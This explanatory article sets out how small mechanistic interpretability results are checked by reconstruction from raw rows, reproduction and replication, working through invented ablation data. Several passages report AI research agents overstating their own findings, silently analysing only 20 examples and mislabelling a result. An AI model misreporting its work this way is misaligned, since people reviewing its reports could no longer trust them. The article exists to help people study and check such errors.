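# Independent reconstruction, different-hardware reproduction and human review of small interpretability results

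## What is a small interpretability result, and where can it go wrong?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's many millions of numbers, so the finished network can do things that its developers cannot explain step by step. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories and universities, divides the work of explaining a network into three steps: break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

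An interpretability result is small when it rests on one team's experiment, with one or a few models and a few hundred examples. Other people can check it by recomputing its numbers from the saved measurements, running the experiment again on another type of processor, or asking someone with no stake in the claim to examine the claim, the code and the data. These checks catch different errors, and they all differ from replication, which tests the claim on newly gathered evidence.

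### Inside a small language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total at each position, and later layers use that total as their input.

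GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied heavily, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Training fixed its 117 million weights, and the model uses them to compute a new set of numbers, called activations, for each prompt. At the end of a run, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

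Much of the field's evidence comes from tasks with a one-word answer. One of the best known is indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. They measured success by the logit difference, the model's score for the right answer (Mary) minus its score for a chosen wrong answer (John). The mean across 100,000 prompts was 3.56. Probability grows exponentially with the logit, so on a prompt with a difference of 3.56 the model rates Mary about 35 times as probable as John. The measure usefully cancels anything that raises both names' scores equally, such as a component that only signals that a name comes next.

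Researchers test which parts of a model matter by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component's output to see how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version sets the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the component's usual level. They instead replaced the output with its average over reference prompts containing unrelated random names. That average preserves the information that a name belongs in this place, but not which name.

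Activation patching is more selective: the researcher copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to test its causal effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and saves the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The third uses the corrupted prompt again, with one component's activation overwritten by the saved value. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that matters here. Writing LD for the logit difference between Paris and Rome, the usual score is

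$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still treats this kind of normalised score as standard. Activations can also be copied from the corrupted run into the clean one, but Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions test different things. Copying from clean into corrupted tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from corrupted into clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

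A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. When they ablated everything outside it except the MLPs, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. However, other circuits may fit the same behaviour equally well.

### An invented experiment

Suppose a team takes a small language model and a few hundred prompts of the Mary-and-John type. For each prompt, it runs the unmodified model and records the logit difference, then ablates one attention head, runs the prompt again and records the new logit difference. Each prompt yields one row with a "before" and an "after" value. These per-example measurements, saved before any filtering, averaging or plotting, are the raw rows. Even six of them are enough to expose some arithmetic mistakes.

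The team reduces the rows to one number and reports that the head accounts for 62% of the behaviour. It explains this result by saying that the head copies the right name to the end of the sentence, and it states that nobody has described this head before.

The 62% is how far the logit difference falls when the invented team overwrites this head in this particular way on these prompts. Even if every step behind the figure is sound, readers may take "accounts for 62%" to mean a share of a whole, with 38% left for the other heads. Ablation percentages do not add up like that. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When they ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little of this work took it over. Some heads also lower the logit difference, so removing them raises it.

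### From the weights to the claim

A claim like the team's passes through several stages, each with its own typical fault. Many of the real cases below come from *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), which examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them by an AI research agent. The evaluators were human experts and an AI that could run the code.

The experiment starts from a set of weights and a list of prompts, and it can run on the wrong weights without anyone noticing. In one of the agent's projects, a search for circuits related to uncertainty, the study switched to GPT-2 medium without explanation. A fallback line in the code had loaded that model when the first choice failed to load. For the invented team, the equivalent would be a 62% that came from a different model than the one they were discussing.

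In the model runs, the most common problem is probably an intervention that the report describes too loosely for anyone to repeat. "We ablated the head" could mean replacing its output with zeros, an average, or a value from another prompt, at every position in the sentence or at only one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the circuit of Wang and colleagues under several such variants. The original method had given a faithfulness score of 87%, but the variant that arguably matched the original hypothesis best gave a median well over 100%.

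The runs produce the raw rows, and the likely fault at this point is that the team saved too little. If it kept only averages, nobody can recompute anything. If it kept the logit difference but not the two logits behind it, nobody can tell whether the score for Mary fell or the score for John rose, which Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking. They also recommend keeping results in one large table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each measure. Similar gaps occur in published work by people. Bai and colleagues found that the repository for a paper on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for some of the tests the paper reports.

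Filtering and averaging come next, and either can change the result. An agent in the same set of projects computed a correlation score on only the first 20 examples and reported 0.66 without mentioning the cut; the score on the full data was 0.72. The result can also depend on whether a team averages the logit differences and then takes a percentage, or takes a percentage for each prompt and then averages those. Wang and colleagues used the first method for their circuit, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher figures for the same circuit. When the model barely prefers the right name on a prompt, the denominator is close to zero and the percentage can be enormous. Some single prompts in Miller and colleagues' data reached tens of thousands of percent.

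A report can mislabel the result of a correct calculation. In a project on multilingual instructions, an agent reported a support value of +0.13 for a neuron as though it described the whole task. Human reviewers noticed that the value came from the translation part alone.

Verbal explanations tend to be stronger than the measurements justify. An agent that repeated the Mary-and-John study concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means that the circuit on its own slightly favoured the wrong name. Human experts also use labels that fit only loosely. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a head in a small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had described as a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the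 current one. Over 150 ordinary text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

The last stage is the claim that the finding is new, and the obvious way to go wrong is to miss an earlier result. Activation patching, for example, is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, so a search under one name can miss work published under another. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had already described the kind of heads the invented team found, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

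### Why small results are exposed, and why they are worth having

Samples in this field are often small. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent 20 prompts per task. *A Implies B* (2024), on logical reasoning in language models, used 60 samples in most of its experiments, and *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), on a network that predicts a property of elliptic curves, averaged its patching results over 200 pairs. Whether that is enough depends on how much the effect varies between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that, for the circuit of Wang and colleagues, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. If the scores followed a bell curve with that spread, an average over 60 prompts would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way, and an average over 20 about 16 points. The real scores include extreme outliers, so these margins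 are probably too narrow. A reported figure of 62% from 20 prompts could therefore reflect anything from under half of the behaviour to more than three quarters.

Researchers also have many defensible analysis choices. Miller and colleagues list six decisions that go into an ablation experiment, and found that seven well-known studies had each combined them differently. When Zhang and Nanda changed only how they corrupted the prompt, from swapping a name to adding random noise, different heads came out as important. Even estimates of how well GPT-2 small performs the Mary-and-John task vary. Wang and colleagues give 99.3%, counting every prompt on which Mary scores higher than John. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, give 92% for answers that the model generates freely, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives 79.7%.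 The prompts differ too, so all three figures could be right. But a team that tries several options and reports only the most striking one can produce an impressive number without doing anything dishonest, and a reader who sees only that number can't tell that the team tried others.

A small result also tends to come from one code base, one machine and one team. A bug in the code gives the same wrong answer each time the team runs it, so the team's own reruns are weak evidence that the result is correct. Different types of processor can round and add numbers slightly differently, which seldom matters for a large effect but may matter for a small one. A team that shares one set of assumptions may not notice that the result depends on them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions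 about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that their methods meant the two could not be compared. Lan and colleagues argue that the field still has no standard system for auditing its experiments.

Increasingly, the "team" is an AI agent that wrote both the code and the report. This removes a safeguard, because a colleague writing up someone else's numbers may question one that looks odd. Bai and colleagues report that research agents often present positive results on weak evidence. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model behind their agent, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorised published findings on at least one of the tasks they tested, so an agent's agreement with the literature may partly come from recall.

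These are reasons to check small results, but poor reasons to stop producing them. The work needs little computing power. GPT-2 small takes up roughly half a gigabyte at four bytes per weight, and an ordinary laptop can manage the two short runs per prompt that the invented experiment needs. A one-token answer is easy to score and to compare with earlier work. Lan and colleagues point out that the field needs fewer resources than many others and grew up largely in open online communities. Outsiders can therefore test a claim soon after it appears, if the researchers release what they used. Wang and colleagues published the code for all their experiments. Raising the doubt about the previous-token head in Pythia-160M took 150 text samples and a model that anyone can download.

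## How does reconstruction from raw rows differ from reproduction and replication?

Reconstruction from raw rows, a descriptive phrase rather than an established term, means recomputing the reported numbers from those rows with independently written code, without running the model. Suppose the invented team, which reported that one attention head accounts for 62% of the Mary-and-John behaviour, publishes its raw rows, its code and the name of its model. An outsider can start by opening the file of "before" and "after" logit differences, writing a new script that follows the team's description of the analysis, and checking whether it produces 62%.

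In a reproduction, the outsider runs the same experiment again with the same model weights, inputs and method. She runs the team's code on the team's prompts, which generates a new set of rows. If she does this on a different type of processor and keeps everything else as constant as possible, it is a different-hardware reproduction.

A replication tests the same claim with new evidence. A researcher might write new prompts, program the ablation from scratch, or look for a similar head in another model. Haklay and colleagues did something similar when they tested the "previous-token head" on ordinary text.

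Reconstruction starts from the raw rows, so the outsider takes everything before them on trust. Reproduction starts from the weights and prompts but still relies on the original team's choices and code. Replication replaces at least one thing the team chose or built.

### Conflicting vocabularies

Other fields make similar distinctions but disagree about what to call them. In the early 1990s, Jon Claerbout and others who processed seismic recordings began to use "reproducible research" for work published with all the data and code needed to regenerate its results. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) summarises a review by Barba (2018), who found three patterns of usage. Some fields use "reproducibility" and "replicability" interchangeably. Some use "reproducibility" for regenerating results from the original data and code, and "replicability" for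 confirming them with new data. Others reverse these two meanings.

The National Academies committee defined reproducibility as obtaining consistent results with the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. It defined replicability as obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question and each collect their own data. A study can count as a replication even if the original investigators run it in their own laboratory.

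The word "data" is ambiguous in interpretability. Running a model on 300 prompts produces 300 new rows, so if the rows are the data, every rerun counts as a replication. The committee's phrase "input data" better fits the prompts. On that reading, a rerun with the same prompts is a reproduction, which matches the definition above.

The committee's definition does not treat reconstruction as a separate case, however. It applies when the second researcher reuses the original code, and it does not distinguish between starting from the rows and starting from the model. A US National Science Foundation subcommittee came closer to describing reconstruction in a 2015 definition, quoted in the National Academies workshop summary *Statistical Challenges in Assessing and Fostering the Reproducibility of Scientific Results* (2016). In the subcommittee's example, a second researcher uses the same raw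 data to rebuild the analysis files and implement the same statistical analysis. The subcommittee called this "reproducibility" and considered it a minimum condition for believing a finding.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computer science research, has used both sets of meanings. It awards badges to papers whose results another team has also obtained. Under its 2016 scheme, "Results Replicated" meant that the other team had used the authors' artifacts, such as code and datasets, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it had not. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two terms to match usage outside computing. ACM did not alter documents that already carried badges, so "Results Reproduced" can have opposite meanings on a paper from 2019 and one from 2021. The definition of reproducibility on the archived page for the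 old scheme, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, is now inconsistent. Its heading specifies a different experimental setup, but its text describes the same setup.

The two sets of definitions still conflict in some cases after the swap, because ACM's distinction depends on who does the work and whose artifacts they use, while the National Academies' depends on the data. If the invented team tests its own claim on new prompts, it has attempted a replication in the National Academies' sense but not in ACM's, because ACM reserves both "reproduction" and "replication" for work by a different team.

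*What does research reproducibility mean?* (Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis, 2016) keeps the single term "reproducibility" and divides it into three kinds. Methods reproducibility means that researchers report their procedures and data in enough detail for someone else to repeat the procedures exactly. Results reproducibility means that a new study with closely similar procedures obtains matching results. Inferential reproducibility means that people reach qualitatively similar conclusions from a new study or from a fresh analysis of the same data.

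Reconstruction and reproduction both test methods reproducibility, and most replications test results reproducibility. Inferential reproducibility is separate and concerns whether people draw the same conclusions from the same results. For example, a reader can accept every number in the AI agent's Mary-and-John study and still reject its conclusion that the results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. An independent reviewer is better able than a script to find that kind of problem.

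### What stays the same and what changes

Because these terms have no settled meanings, anyone reporting a check should also list which of six things changed: the raw rows, the model's weights, the prompts, the code, the hardware and the team. The table shows these for each check and includes independent review for comparison. Its entries on faults follow from the definitions, not from a count of real errors.

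| Check | Held fixed | Varied | Faults it can expose | Faults it cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Rows, and therefore the weights, prompts, experiment code and hardware behind them | Analysis code; preferably the team | Arithmetic slips, undisclosed filters, an averaging method other than the one reported | Wrong weights, a faulty ablation, badly chosen prompts |
| Reproduction | Weights, prompts, code, type of hardware | Rows; often the team | Missing files, undocumented settings, published rows that the code does not generate | Bugs in the shared code, badly chosen prompts |
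| Different-hardware reproduction | Weights, prompts, code | Hardware, rows; often the team | The same faults as a reproduction, plus dependence on one type of processor | Bugs in the shared code, badly chosen prompts |
| Replication with a new implementation | Weights, prompts | Code, rows; usually the team | Bugs in the original code, a method described too loosely to repeat | Badly chosen prompts, flaws in a method that both versions follow |
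| Replication with new prompts | Weights, usually the code | Prompts, rows; sometimes the team | A result that depended on the original sample | Bugs in code that both runs share |
| Replication in another model | Usually the method and type of prompt | Weights, rows; often the team | A claim that extends to too many models | An error about the original model alone |
| Independent review | Everything, unless the reviewer runs further checks | The person judging the work | Explanations stronger than the measurements, unsuitable methods, overlooked earlier work | Faults that leave no trace in the materials |

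Changing more things gives a broader test, but it makes a disagreement harder to explain. If a new team writes its own code, chooses its own prompts and gets 30% instead of 62%, the cause could be the code, the prompts or an arithmetic mistake in the original report. If reconstruction from the original rows also gives 62%, an arithmetic mistake is unlikely. Rerunning the original code on the new prompts would then help show whether the code or the prompts caused the difference. This is a good reason to do the easier checks first, even though they test less.

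### Two papers that separate the layers

Two papers from 2026 draw these lines in describing their own results. Neither is about interpretability, but the distinctions carry over directly.

*More Context, Same Budget* (Nguy, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which passages to retrieve for a question within a fixed limit on the amount of text. Of 7,405 questions, the new method found all the required evidence for 1,952 where the standard method did not, and the reverse was true for 192. The net gain is 1,760 questions, or 23.8 percentage points. Readers can check that arithmetic from the counts alone. A verifier also recomputed the main result, its statistical intervals and the breakdown by question type from a sealed package of per-question outcomes.

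The package did not contain the Wikipedia text from which both methods retrieved passages, so the verifier could not rerun the retrieval. Nguy treats recomputation and rerunning as separate claims about reproducibility, and makes only the first. The paper also withholds details of the method that an outside team would need for a full replication. Limiting the claim to recomputation is useful, but the paper does not name the verifier, so readers cannot easily judge how independent the recomputation was.

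A question in Nguy's data about the basketball player Jimmy Butler illustrates the difference. One of the benchmark's official references for it pointed outside the available range of the article, and every method tested on the question failed. The verifier could confirm that the row recorded a failure, but finding the cause requires the source documents, because a row for a bad reference looks the same as a row for a retrieval error.

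In *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, Lee (2026) studied how simple networks that process a sequence step by step retain information in the presence of noise. The release has separate commands for verifying the files, recomputing the results from saved outputs, and repeating the training. The file check relies on a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character changes. Lee warns that a successful hash check "is not an independent repetition of an experiment". It shows that an outsider has the files Lee published, including any mistakes in them.

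Hashes can also differ when a reproduction has succeeded. Lee ran the same code with the same random seeds under two operating systems with different mathematical libraries. The resulting matrices differed by less than 10⁻¹⁴ in absolute terms, but their hashes did not match. Lee therefore defines reproduction as agreement on key numerical quantities rather than identical files.

The paper also includes what Lee calls a replication. Lee generated 16 sets of random networks that no earlier run had used, trained on them with the same design, and found the predicted effect in all 16. Lee notes that rerunning those 16 now would be a reproduction, because the outcome is already known. The new sets made chance a less likely explanation, but they came from the same design and kind of network, and Lee accepts that they do not widen the scope of the claim.

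### Borderline cases

Another team running the original code on the original prompts counts as some form of reproduction in all the current vocabularies. A new team is still useful because it lacks the forgotten settings and unshared files on the first team's machine. But it inherits every bug in the code, so if the code overwrites the neighbouring head by mistake, both teams will get 62% and attribute the result to the wrong head.

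New code on the same prompts is a reconstruction if it only reads the saved rows. If it runs the model and repeats the ablation, the work is a replication with a new implementation, since the measurements no longer depend on the original code. Other vocabularies would probably classify this second case differently. The National Academies require new data for a replication, and the prompts are the same. Under ACM's current rules, as sysartifacts' *Badges* sets them out for authors, "Results Reproduced" covers work that uses the original authors' artifacts "in part", and a list of prompts is an artifact.

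This is a narrow kind of replication, so "replicated with new code on the original prompts" is more accurate than "replicated", which would overstate it. Lee compared the main program with a second version written with another software library, and the two versions' main scores agreed to within a billionth on four pilot cases. Lee says that such checks concern the implementation and not the science. For the invented team, similar agreement would make a programming error less likely but would leave the choice of prompts and ablation method untested.

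Running the same model on new prompts is a replication, even if the original team does it. Putting new names into the same sentence template tests only whether the first sample was lucky, while writing sentences with a different structure also tests whether the result depends on the template. Counting prompts or runs can exaggerate how much new evidence there is. Lee's replication, for example, involved 320 training runs, but Lee counts only the 16 sets of networks as independent, because the runs within a set are repeats or paired comparisons.

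A replication's figure need not match the original exactly. The National Academies count two studies as consistent if their results agree within the uncertainty of the system being studied. If each average comes from 60 prompts and has a margin of error of about 9 points, an original result of 62% and a new result of 55% do not contradict each other.

The last case is an AI agent used by the original authors. If the agent reruns its own code, that is a reproduction by the same team, which ACM would call "repeatability". If it writes a new script to recompute the 62% from the rows, the work counts as a reconstruction only if the script is independent. An agent with access to the original code can copy its mistakes, and an agent given the target can keep adjusting its script until it gets 62%. A new session of the same AI model without that access may still make the same choices, such as how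 to average. The result is more convincing if an outsider gives a different model only the rows and the written method, and withholds the reported figure until the model has finished.

*Automated Reproducibility Has a Problem Statement Problem* (Snelleman, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) defines reproducibility in a way that would exclude the original authors' agent. The definition requires independent investigators, working from the original authors' documentation, to conduct similar experiments whose outcomes support the original hypotheses. The paper also describes earlier evaluations of AI agents that used the term "reproducibility" for quite different tasks. Starace and colleagues did not allow agents to use a paper's code, so the agents were attempting a replication with a new implementation. Hu and colleagues gave an agent the paper and its data and had it rate the study's reproducibility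 from 1 to 4. To interpret a claim that an AI agent "reproduced" a finding, readers therefore need to know what the agent received and what it did.

### How much a pass is worth

Goodman and colleagues caution against misunderstandings that arise when people use reproducibility as a substitute for truth. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, helps to show how far apart the two can be. If "right" means that the claim about the model is true, then

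$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})+P(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

People tend to forget the probability that a wrong result would pass. In an invented example, 100 of 200 small interpretability results are right, so a reader who picks one starts at 50% confidence. If right results pass reconstruction 95% of the time and wrong ones 82% of the time, 177 results pass. Of those, 95 are right, so a pass raises confidence only to about 54%. Of the 23 that fail, 5 are right, so a failure lowers confidence to about 22%.

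The 82% is high because many errors don't affect the arithmetic. A team can load the wrong model, ablate the wrong head or choose unusual prompts, and still calculate the percentage correctly. Right results sometimes fail because a reported number can be wrong even when the claim is true. For example, the agent that computed its correlation on only the first 20 examples would fail a reconstruction on the full data, but a claim that the correlation was positive would still hold.

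Suppose that right results pass a replication 80% of the time and wrong ones 44% of the time. Of the 124 results that pass, 80 are right, so confidence rises to about 65%. A passed replication raises confidence more than a passed reconstruction, even though right results fail more often, because wrong results pass much less often. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, which is about 1.16 for the reconstruction and 1.82 for the replication. A failed replication lowers confidence slightly less than a failed reconstruction does, to about 26%, because a right result has more ways to fail when the evidence is new.

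Repeating a weak check adds little confidence. If a second person reconstructs the 62% from the same rows, confidence should stay close to 54%, because a wrong result that passed once probably has its fault somewhere other than the arithmetic and will nearly always pass again. Treating the two passes as independent would raise confidence to about 57%, which is too high. A pass on both the reconstruction and the replication would give about 68%, if the two checks are independent for right results and for wrong ones.

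A check that every result would pass adds no confidence. Lee's first attempt at the replication had a similar problem. It included a test that the random seeds were new, but because of a programming error, the test could not detect a violation for those networks. Under rules fixed in advance, this invalidated all 32 parts of the run, so Lee corrected the test and ran the experiment again.

A passed reconstruction is weak evidence for the claim about the model, but it can be strong evidence for the narrower claim that 62% follows from the saved rows. Again using invented numbers, if correct calculations pass 95% of the time and incorrect ones 5%, a pass raises confidence in the calculation from 50% to 95%.

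## What can recomputing the numbers from raw rows reveal?

Reconstructing a result from raw rows takes little compute and no graphics processor, even for a large study. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 language models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings of the testing software, and released a record of which answers were correct. The record contains more than a million values, and the accompanying script recalculates every number in the paper from them in about ten seconds.

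Such records can also reveal patterns that averages hide. Parupudi ranked the models and compared each neighbouring pair on the questions where neither model's result changed across the 26 settings. On those questions, five of the 11 pairs had identical results and four more differed on only one question. The ranking therefore depended almost entirely on questions whose outcome changed with the settings.

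Running Parupudi's script would confirm that the records and the paper agree, but it would also repeat any mistake in the script. In a reconstruction, the checker therefore writes a new script.

### What to save

Someone outside the invented team should be able to tell from each row which run produced it, and to recalculate the result without asking the team.

| Field | What to record | What a checker can do with it |
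|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Full text, an identifying number, the sentence template | Count prompts, find duplicates, compare templates |
| Model | Name and exact version of the weights | Notice rows from a different model |
| Component | Layer, head and token positions | Confirm that every row describes the same intervention |
| Ablation | Replacement value and any reference prompts behind it | Tell a zero from an average |
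| Clean values | Logits for Mary and John in the unmodified run | Recalculate the logit difference |
| Ablated values | The same two logits after the ablation | See which of the two moved |
| Seed | The number that starts any random process | Recreate random samples |
| Exclusion flag | Whether the team left the row out, and why | Calculate the result with and without it |

Some of these fields may become useful only when someone reanalyzes the data. Miller and colleagues found that the best-known Mary-and-John circuit scored consistently higher on prompts that mention the wrong name first. Finding that pattern requires a file that includes the prompts or their templates. They also found that the score rose as more reference prompts went into the average that replaced each ablated output, so the record should also include the size of the reference set.

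Excluded rows should stay in the file with a flag. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, a study of why people disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, Choi (2026) removed 54 rows because their ID numbers appeared twice. The original plan did not include this removal, so Choi listed it as a deviation, which lets readers decide whether it matters.

Each record should also identify the run that produced it. *Mingbird* (2026), which describes software for running small language models as agents, comes with an archive of 288 results, each listing where the files from that attempt are stored. The archive also includes a file showing how the program that ran the experiments differed from the released version. Teams often make small changes like these during an experiment and later forget them.

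### Freezing the file

Before analysing the rows, the team should save a read-only copy and publish the copy's hash. The checker recalculates the hash after receiving the file. If the team has deleted an awkward row since publishing the hash, the two hashes will differ.

The value of this step depends on who holds the hash. Choi wrote down the analysis plan before running the main tests, but in a log that Choi controlled, and the paper does not present the date as independently confirmed. A hash kept in the team's own repository has the same limitation. Depositing the hash with a public archive gives better evidence of the date, but would not reveal any changes the team made before the deposit.

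### Writing the analysis again

The checker then receives the rows and the written method, but not the original script or result, since either could steer her towards the same answer. She writes her own script, notes where the method was unclear and she had to guess, and records her answer before seeing the reported result.

Some recent projects with AI agents use similar precautions. Bai and colleagues did not let the agent that reran each experiment read the original report, and had a separate agent compare the results. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, an auditor reads only the files the agent saved and traces every number to the command that produced it. The agent is told that missing evidence counts as failure.

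A recomputed number should match the reported one to within rounding, because the model isn't run again and nothing else adds variation. A reported 62% should come out between 61.5% and 62.5%. Calculations that use random resampling can vary slightly, but recording the seed removes most of that variation. Parupudi's analysis draws all its random numbers from one seeded generator, and two runs produce identical files.

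### Six rows, several answers

Suppose that the invented team's file has only six rows.

| Prompt | Clean logit difference | Ablated logit difference | Fall | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −20% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 180% |

On prompt 4, the ablation slightly improved the model's performance. On prompt 6, it reduced the logit difference by more than 100%, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

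One way to summarise the table is to divide the sum of the falls by the sum of the clean values. This ratio of means is 9.3 / 15.0, or 62%. The mean of the six shares in the last column is 65.8%, and their median, halfway between the third and fourth largest, is 55%.

The first two figures differ because they give the rows different weights. If $c_i$ is the clean value in row $i$, $a_i$ the ablated value and $s_i$ the share lost, then

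$$\frac{\sum_i (c_i-a_i)}{\sum_i c_i}=\sum_i w_i s_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

So the ratio of means is also an average of the shares, weighted by each row's clean value. Row 6 has a weight of about 3% (0.5 / 15.0), compared with about 17% (one sixth) in the plain mean of shares. Removing row 6 would lower the ratio of means from 62% to 57.9% and the mean of shares from 65.8% to 43%.

A team might reasonably decide that the head's effect means little where the model barely prefers the right name, and drop the two rows with clean values below 1.

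| Summary | All six rows | Without rows 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Mean of shares | 65.8% | 58.8% |
| Median share | 55.0% | 55.0% |

A team must also choose how to treat negative shares. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports negative ratios unchanged because the sign is informative. Setting the −20% to zero instead would give a mean share of 69.2%.

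Published work on circuits varies in the same way. Wang and colleagues used a ratio of means for their Mary-and-John circuit, while *The Validation Gap* (2025), on how language models check arithmetic, uses a mean of per-prompt ratios. In the second study, a different average might change the circuit as well as its score, because the search adds connections until the score falls between 99% and 101%. Mueller and colleagues remark that researchers often define such scores ad hoc.

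Both averages are valid. The ratio of means gives the share of the total logit difference that disappeared, and the mean of shares gives the average share lost per prompt. The ratio is usually the safer headline figure because prompts with tiny clean values cannot dominate it, but readers need to know which one is reported.

### How an unstated choice becomes visible

Suppose the team reports that ablating the head "removes 62% of the logit difference on average". The checker reads this as the average of the shares removed in each row, and gets 65.8%. The gap is too large to come from rounding, so she looks for its cause.

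She first confirms the hash, the number of rows and the exclusion flags. Then she compares any intermediate figures in the report with her own. The mean clean value is 2.5 across all six rows but 3.5 without rows 4 and 6, so a reported 3.5 would show that the team had dropped two prompts. If the report gives 2.5, she checks the averaging method by trying the ratio of means, which gives 62.0%. The team's arithmetic was correct, but its description of the method fitted two calculations.

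If the report had given 59%, none of the three summaries of the full file would match it, but the mean of shares without rows 4 and 6 would. That would suggest that the team left out those two rows without mentioning it.

A match found by trial and error still needs confirmation. A checker can produce many of the whole percentages between 55% and 70% by combining two ways to average, several possible cut-offs and different treatments of negative values, so one may match by accident. She can test her explanation on a second reported figure, such as the result for another head, or ask the authors. Her report should give her first answer as well as the one that eventually matched, because the first shows how a reader would interpret the written method.

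The rows also let a reader calculate results that the team did not report. The model prefers the right name in all six clean runs, and in five of the six after the ablation. Someone who read only that the head accounts for 62% of the behaviour might expect far more wrong answers.

### The acronym circuit

One of the projects that Bai and colleagues evaluated contains a real case of an unstated choice. An AI agent was asked to repeat a study of how GPT-2 predicts three-letter acronyms, such as "CEO" after "Chief Executive Officer". It reported a correlation of 0.66 instead of 0.72, where the correlation measured the quality of the circuit it found.

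An AI evaluator then repeated the experiment from the plan and the code. It found an overlapping circuit, but the discrepancy in the correlation appeared in all three of its runs. The agent's stated method was to use the full dataset, but one line of code stopped its loop after 20 examples, which caused the discrepancy. The human expert who examined the project did not notice this.

The evaluator found the problem by rerunning the model, but a raw row for every example would have been enough to find it. A checker would have calculated 0.72 from those rows, looked for a subset that gave 0.66, and probably tried the first 20 early on. If the agent had saved only the 20 rows it used, the recalculated figure would have matched the reported one, but the file would have been much shorter than the dataset described in the written method. The checker should therefore count the rows before calculating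 anything.

The mistake made the circuit look slightly worse, so the agent was not choosing the examples that flattered its result. The difference is also small for a sample of 20 examples. If each example contributed one data point and the values roughly followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.66 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.85. More seriously, a reader would have thought the 0.66 was much more precise than it was.

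### How often published numbers can be recomputed

The best figures come from social science, where several teams have tried to recompute published results from shared data. The teams report widely different rates, partly because they tested different things.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, a dataset and the published paper for each of 180 studies. The model had to write its own analysis code without seeing the original. The paper contained the published result, but the team told the model not to copy it. They averaged five runs per study and compared the effect sizes as Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations.

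For 11 studies, no run gave a usable effect size. Among the other 169, the model came within 0.05 of the published value in 24% and within 0.20 in 50%. It reached the same overall conclusion in 80%.

For some of these studies, the original data were unavailable and the model received data from a later replication, so a mismatch may not mean the analysis was wrong. A group of 82 studies, most with the original data, is a better test of recomputation. In that group, the model came within 0.05 in 40% of cases, and human analysts of the same studies did so in 28%. The model agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of cases and the humans in 83%. These figures don't show that the model was more accurate, because the humans could choose their own analysis, while the model was told to test the paper's claim.

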